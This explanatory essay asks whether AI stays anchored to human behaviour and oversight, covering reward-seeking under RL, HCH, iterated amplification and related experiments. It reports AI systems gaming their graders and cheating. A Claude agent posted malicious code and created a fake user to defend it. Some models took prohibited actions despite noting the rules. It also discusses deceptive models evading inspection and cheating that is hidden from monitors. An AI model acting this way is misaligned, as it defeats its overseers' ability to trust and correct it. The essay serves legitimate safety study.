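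None of this proves that RL made models less human-anchored, because people look up answers too. A better test would follow the same model as RL proceeds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests four stages of the RL run behind OpenAI's o3, without its safety training. The researchers gave the model at each stage made-up documents about what its grader prefers and what someone else, such as the user, prefers, then measured whose preferences it followed. They cite earlier work in which reasoning about the grader became more common over the same run. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RL and found no sign that RL made it favor its grader's preferences. Perhaps that takes more RL than Olmo 3 had, or a different kind.

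Christiano expected in 2016 that developers would replace or augment imitation, and he now warns about the training they added. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In Field's summary, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation and, when a human maintainer got in the way, created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

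People invented that trick, and a base model's training data surely describes it. An optimiser can amplify acts that are rare among people, although one incident can't show whether RL was responsible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

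### Can people still read the reasoning?

A model that no longer stays close to human behaviour may still be human-anchored in the second sense, that people can check its work. Current models write out their reasoning before acting, and some of it is frank. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites 2025 work in which frontier models trained with RL on programming tasks stated in their reasoning that they intended to cheat.

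More recent models still do something similar. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions, then took those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. A person reading along could have caught both, but would have had to step in before the model acted, because noticing the rule did not stop either model.

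AISI counted cheating by having another language model read each agent's reasoning and actions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute calls its rates lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. The transcripts are good evidence that some reasoning was still readable in 2026, but they can't show how much cheating left no trace in the reasoning. Researchers could estimate this by planting tasks where cheating always leaves a record elsewhere, such as in a hidden log, and counting how often the reasoning mentions the cheating.

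The answer could also change with training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, RL will make the model mention cheating less often, whether or not it cheats less.

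## Can copies of an imitated human be organised into a better institution?

RL makes a model more capable by pushing it away from human behaviour. Christiano proposed exceeding an individual's abilities in another way, by imitating one person and organising many copies of the imitation into a team. Developers could then design an institution and fill it with copies of somebody they trust, instead of having to find an existing institution that is both capable and safe.

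The ideal version is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose Hana has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. So when she consults it, she is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

We can define this without going in a circle by building it up one level at a time:

HCH₀(Q) = Hana's answer to question Q on her own

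HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = Hana's answer to Q when she can put questions to HCHₙ

HCH is the limit of these answers as n grows, if there is one. If every copy above the bottom level asks ten questions, HCH₆ contains 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 copies of Hana. If each works for only 15 minutes, together they do about 278,000 hours of thinking.

Christiano suggested that HCH might be the best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, meaning roughly what Hana would conclude with all the time and help she wanted. He was unsure whether HCH would live up to this. If Hana is more guarded, the system is safer but less capable.

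### Where should Hana buy a house?

Suppose Hana would consider 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and cares about 20 features of a neighbourhood. Her question travels down the tree and back as follows:

1. Hana splits the list of 6,000 neighbourhoods in half and asks two copies to find the best one in each half.
2. Each copy splits its list again and asks two more. After at most 13 splits, every copy at the bottom has a single neighbourhood.
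3. That copy asks 20 others about one feature each, such as safety, price or the distance to a park.
4. It combines their answers into a short judgment of the neighbourhood and sends it up.
5. Each copy above compares the two judgments it receives and passes on the better one, until Hana chooses between the last two.

This takes 131,999 people, including Hana. At 15 minutes each, they do about 16 years of full-time work in total, but most of them work at the same time, so Hana has her answer in under four hours. The copies also share her tastes, so she doesn't have to explain that she hates traffic noise.

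However, information gets lost on the way up. A copy checking crime figures may notice that the whole street floods every winter. Hana will hear about it only if that copy mentions it and every copy between them passes it on.

In this version, often called weak HCH, the copies exchange only questions and answers. In strong HCH they can also write to each other directly and share a memory. The copy who noticed the flooding could then leave a note for any copy who looks at that city. Shared memory matters even more for questions that require years of learning. If Hana had to design a rocket without knowing calculus, the copies could work out calculus and write it down for later copies.

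Shared memory has a drawback, because it also lets the copies carry out any computation. Each copy could follow simple written instructions without knowing what they are for. Even though every member is a copy of Hana, the whole system might then reason in a way that she would neither recognise nor approve of.

Supporters of HCH have used a chain of guesses to argue that it could solve almost anything. The first guess is that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could perhaps prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If each 20-point drop in IQ makes the proof take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2 billion years. HCH could supply that much thinking. But the argument works only if many short stretches of thought can replace one long one, which is the main point in dispute.

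### Amplify, distil, repeat

Nobody can run a million copies of a person for every question. Iterated amplification is a way of training one model to approximate the tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the following loop:

1. **Amplify.** A person takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to the current model and uses its replies to write an answer.
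2. **Distil.** The model trains on these questions and answers until it can predict the team's answer directly, without the subquestions.
3. **Repeat.** The person now works with the improved model, so the team can answer harder questions than before.

At first the model's replies are useless, and the person can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers and becomes slightly useful as a helper. If every round of copying were perfect and the person always asked ten subquestions, the model would do the work of one person after the first round, 11 after the second, 111 after the third and 1,111,111 after the seventh. Yet each training example would require only 11 pieces of work. To save the person's time, a separate model learns to choose the subquestions and combine the replies.

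The loop has no score for how good an answer is. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two designs for a city's public transport, who asks about costs, risks and who would benefit, then decides how much each should count. They hope the model will learn those values along with the skill, which would anchor it in the third sense, of pursuing aims that people recognise.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that the loop trains the model towards HCH, because a model that perfectly imitates a person consulting that same model is HCH. Reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

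Safety could carry over from each round to the next, as in a proof by induction, but only if several things are true every time:

- The person behaves well in the role, including when the model's replies are strange or wrong.
- A team of trustworthy members is itself trustworthy. The famine reports in an earlier section are a reminder that this does not follow automatically.
- The new model imitates the team closely, even on rare questions, and has no hidden goal of its own.
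- The training questions include the kinds of subquestions the team will ask, as well as those that users ask.

Hubinger proposes that the person and an earlier model inspect the new one for deception whenever it gets a new target to imitate. Together they are at least as strong as whatever the new model was imitating. But the new model could become stronger than its target by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and even a deceptive model weaker than its inspectors might be able to hide from them.

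### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. One was to find where a card ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. To find where it goes after 40 shuffles, the team asks where it goes after 20, then where a card in that position goes after 20 more. A fixed program took the person's place and split every problem correctly.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a problem. So amplification can work when someone already knows how to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real problems.

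The research group Ought tested that part with people. Its *Factored Cognition* lists an experiment called relay programming, in which people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each with a few minutes to work and leave notes for the next person. According to a participant's account, which a critic passed on in an online forum, people spent their turns trying to understand the notes and repeated each other's work. Eventually, by this account, someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

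A defender replied that nobody expected a handful of people to solve hard problems this way without extra tools. The relay was also a line in which each person inherited a half-finished job, whereas HCH is a tree in which each member gets a question that someone chose for them. The notes still helped very little, which is bad news for HCH because it also depends on short written messages.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims backed by their own quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

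| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent, so the method could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. But it missed more than half of the true claims, and Ought can't say whether the extra layer helped. The team also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances rare. Under two other settings, only 60 percent of accepted claims were true.

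The mistakes show what people miss when they see only part of a text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit the claim. Other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could establish this. Judges also tended not to notice when evidence was missing.

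EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, ran a similar test on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The model had to solve arithmetic problems with nested brackets, either all at once or step by step.

| Levels of brackets | Step by step | At once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% |

Dividing the work helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly because one wrong step spoils the answer.

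### What would count as a gain today?

These results are old, and the models were far weaker than current ones. The relay's main problem may also matter less now, because a model that can work alone for hours doesn't need to divide a problem into such small pieces. If it takes four minutes to catch up on the notes, a five-minute turn leaves one minute for work, but an eight-hour turn leaves more than 99 percent of the time.

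Ten copies may well beat one copy that works for the same length of time, but one copy might do just as well if it could work ten times as long, which would make the team harder to justify. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to fix the total computation and vary only whether the model uses it on one long run, on separate runs followed by a vote, or on a tree of questions. They would also need tasks with checkable answers, because the team's confidence in its answers is poor evidence that they are right.

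Christiano and colleagues set a lower standard for training. If ten copies together do even 10 percent better than one, the model can learn from their work, and the next round of the loop can start from the improved model. But that gain won't persuade a developer to use the loop if letting one copy think for longer produces equally good training examples with a tenth of the compute.

### Some problems do not divide

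The critic who reported on the relay calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and thinks that anyone who has worked in a company should expect it to fail. If a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract, the lawyer knows the law and the owner knows the business, but the contract will probably be worse than one drafted by an owner who is also a lawyer. People haven't solved this problem, despite having had centuries and a strong financial incentive to do so.

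An engineer in a related discussion agreed, saying that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never reach that understanding. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, but nobody will see that if the problem goes to someone who knows only about lasers.

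Defenders reply that copies have advantages over employees. They don't compete for promotion, they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel, and developers can add as many coordinators as they like. One defender expected a group of his own copies to do far better than he could alone, once they had time to develop a way of working. The critic accepted this for a small team, but said his own copies would do well mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies.

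Christiano and colleagues also reply that the finished model doesn't have to work in pieces. It is trained only on the questions and the team's answers, so it may learn its own way to solve a problem as a whole. This helps with problems that people can divide only inefficiently, but not with problems for which the team never finds a good answer, because the model would have nothing good to imitate. Every subquestion has to be solvable too, so a single indivisible one in the wrong place can prevent the team from answering the original question.

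### Who made the mistake?

Large organisations also find it hard to work out who deserves credit or blame. If Hana's new house turns out to be damp, any of 131,999 copies might have made the error. Iterated amplification gives the copies no rewards to divide, but Hana still needs to know which step failed before she can change its instructions.

One participant in the forum pointed out that, in economic theory, much of the waste in organisations comes from people with different interests exaggerating their own contributions. Copies would have less reason to do this, although the participant accepted that credit might still be hard to assign even if nobody exaggerated. The critic replied that credit also carries information, which even people with the same goals need. Another participant gave the example of a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but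 spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home.

This is a good example of a problem that shared goals don't remove. It is a weaker objection to HCH, because extra hours of negotiation matter less when labour is nearly free. The example also suggests that copies could reduce the problem by using prices among themselves.

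### Errors that spread and errors that copies share

If an answer depends on 1,000 steps and each is right 99.9 percent of the time, all 1,000 are right only 37 percent of the time. One remedy is to give every step to three copies and take a majority vote. If the copies' errors are independent, this raises the 37 percent to 99.7 percent.

But copies of one person don't make independent errors. If Hana wrongly believes that new houses never have damp, so does every copy. Suppose all the copies share half of the errors at each step and make the other half independently. Three votes then raise the chance of a fully correct answer to only about 61 percent, and more copies hardly help. Some overlap in errors is likely in practice, since AI reviewers also agreed with each other more than with people.

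Developers could reduce the overlap by imitating several different people. But those people would also have different interests, so a team of them would partly lose one of the main advantages of using copies, which is that their interests don't conflict.

The tree selects for some errors. Suppose 120 of the reports on Hana's neighbourhoods, or 1 in 1,000, are far too favourable. The neighbourhoods they describe will tend to win their comparisons, so the house that reaches Hana is much more likely than average to come with a false report.

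The critic fears the same process with ideas. Far down the tree, a copy ignores its question and replies that Hana urgently needs to know something else, with an argument for why. The next copy passes this on if the argument is persuasive, whether or not it is correct. In a large enough tree there are many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that people were most easily persuaded to repeat, even if no one has bad intentions.

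One defence is to let each copy see very little, so that no message is long enough to mislead anyone. Copies could handle only a few words at a time, or follow a manual for splitting every type of question. In one version, researchers write out 100 million permitted questions in advance, with instructions for each. But the more the copies rely on the manual, the less they use Hana's judgment. The system's safety then comes from the researchers' foresight, which removes much of the reason for imitating a person.

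Hubinger is more hopeful, because developers choose the people in the tree and can tell them what not to do. In a forum discussion, he said that a tree of carefully instructed humans is more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe. Someone objected that any system is safe if it may answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim means little without saying how capable the tree has to be. Hubinger accepted the point. Each proposed restriction therefore needs testing on the difficult tasks people want the tree to do.

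### Adding a smarter adviser

Adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, proposed in 2025, keeps the loop but has a trusted person consult an AI adviser slightly smarter than they are, instead of copies of themselves. Strict rules determine which advice the person may use. A new model then learns to imitate the person and adviser working together, takes over the person's role, and gets a smarter adviser of its own.

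The rules are meant to work even if the adviser is hostile. Suppose you can take 6 dollars or open one of ten locked boxes at random. Each box is equally likely to hold 10 dollars or nothing. You can't see inside, but the adviser may be able to.

- The adviser proves that seven of the boxes contain money. Opening a box is worth at least 7 dollars on average, so you should do it.
- The adviser proves this for only five. The other five would normally add 2.50 dollars to the average, for a total of 7.50. But the adviser may have looked inside all ten and told you only about the full ones, so you can count on just 5 dollars and should take the 6.
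- The adviser proves it for five, and you know that the other five are too well locked for the adviser to see into. It can't have hidden anything about them, so the average really is 7.50 dollars and you should open a box.

In the original example, the locks are mathematical functions that are hard to reverse. The third case shows that the adviser must be only slightly smarter, because the person has to know what the adviser can't work out.

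That requirement may be the plan's weakest point. Its main author later doubted that the plan would work as it stands, because a language model does an enormous amount of computation during training and stores the results, so limiting how long it thinks before giving advice doesn't reliably limit what it knows. Even before then, the author had put the chance of catastrophe at about 25 percent if everything was done right. Nobody has yet worked out rules for advice that comes without a proof, which is the kind people usually want.

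The other dispute is about the imitation step. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe, and its author thinks good engineering can fix unfaithful imitation. The researcher who argued that models can't imitate long-term learning objected that even the first round would lose too much, because the successor would be less capable than the person it replaced.

The author answered that better methods should imitate people for longer, including how they learn. The researcher then asked what would happen if developers supplied the missing ability in some other way. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps improving by RL on its score, will soon stop treating the ghosts kindly. The author replied that the plan involved no such training and that each successor would learn by imitation alone.

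If imitation can capture how people learn, it gives the plan both its skill and its safety. If it can't, developers will have to add another kind of training, and Cohen and Hutter's argument will no longer apply to the result. The author also suggested that models that can't learn as people do would not be very dangerous. This holds only for imitators, since a program like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, can improve without imitating anyone.

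### A designed institution or a real one?

A model that imitates journals or companies learns from groups that have existed for decades or centuries. People know roughly how often those groups fail and have built courts, regulators and rival institutions to catch some of the failures. HCH has no comparable track record. The largest tests of it with people involved short puzzles and film reviews, and nobody knows how a million copies of one person would behave.

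A real institution also represents more than one person. When a city council compares two transport plans, councillors from different districts argue about whose bus route to cut. A tree of copies of Hana would decide by her values, however many copies it contained. That is fine for choosing her house, but other residents could reasonably object to having their bus routes decided this way.

An advantage of the designed institution is that its developers can see how it works. Unlike a printed paper, iterated amplification can keep a record of every subquestion, reply and decision. If an answer looks wrong, someone can trace it down the tree to the copy who made the mistake. Developers can also change one instruction and rerun the same question, which nobody can do with a central bank.

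But the distilled model drops this structure and learns to go straight from the question to the answer. Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not follow the steps the team used. Its users are in much the same position as readers of a printed paper. They could check an important answer by running the whole team again, but for Hana's house that would mean 131,999 pieces of work instead of one.
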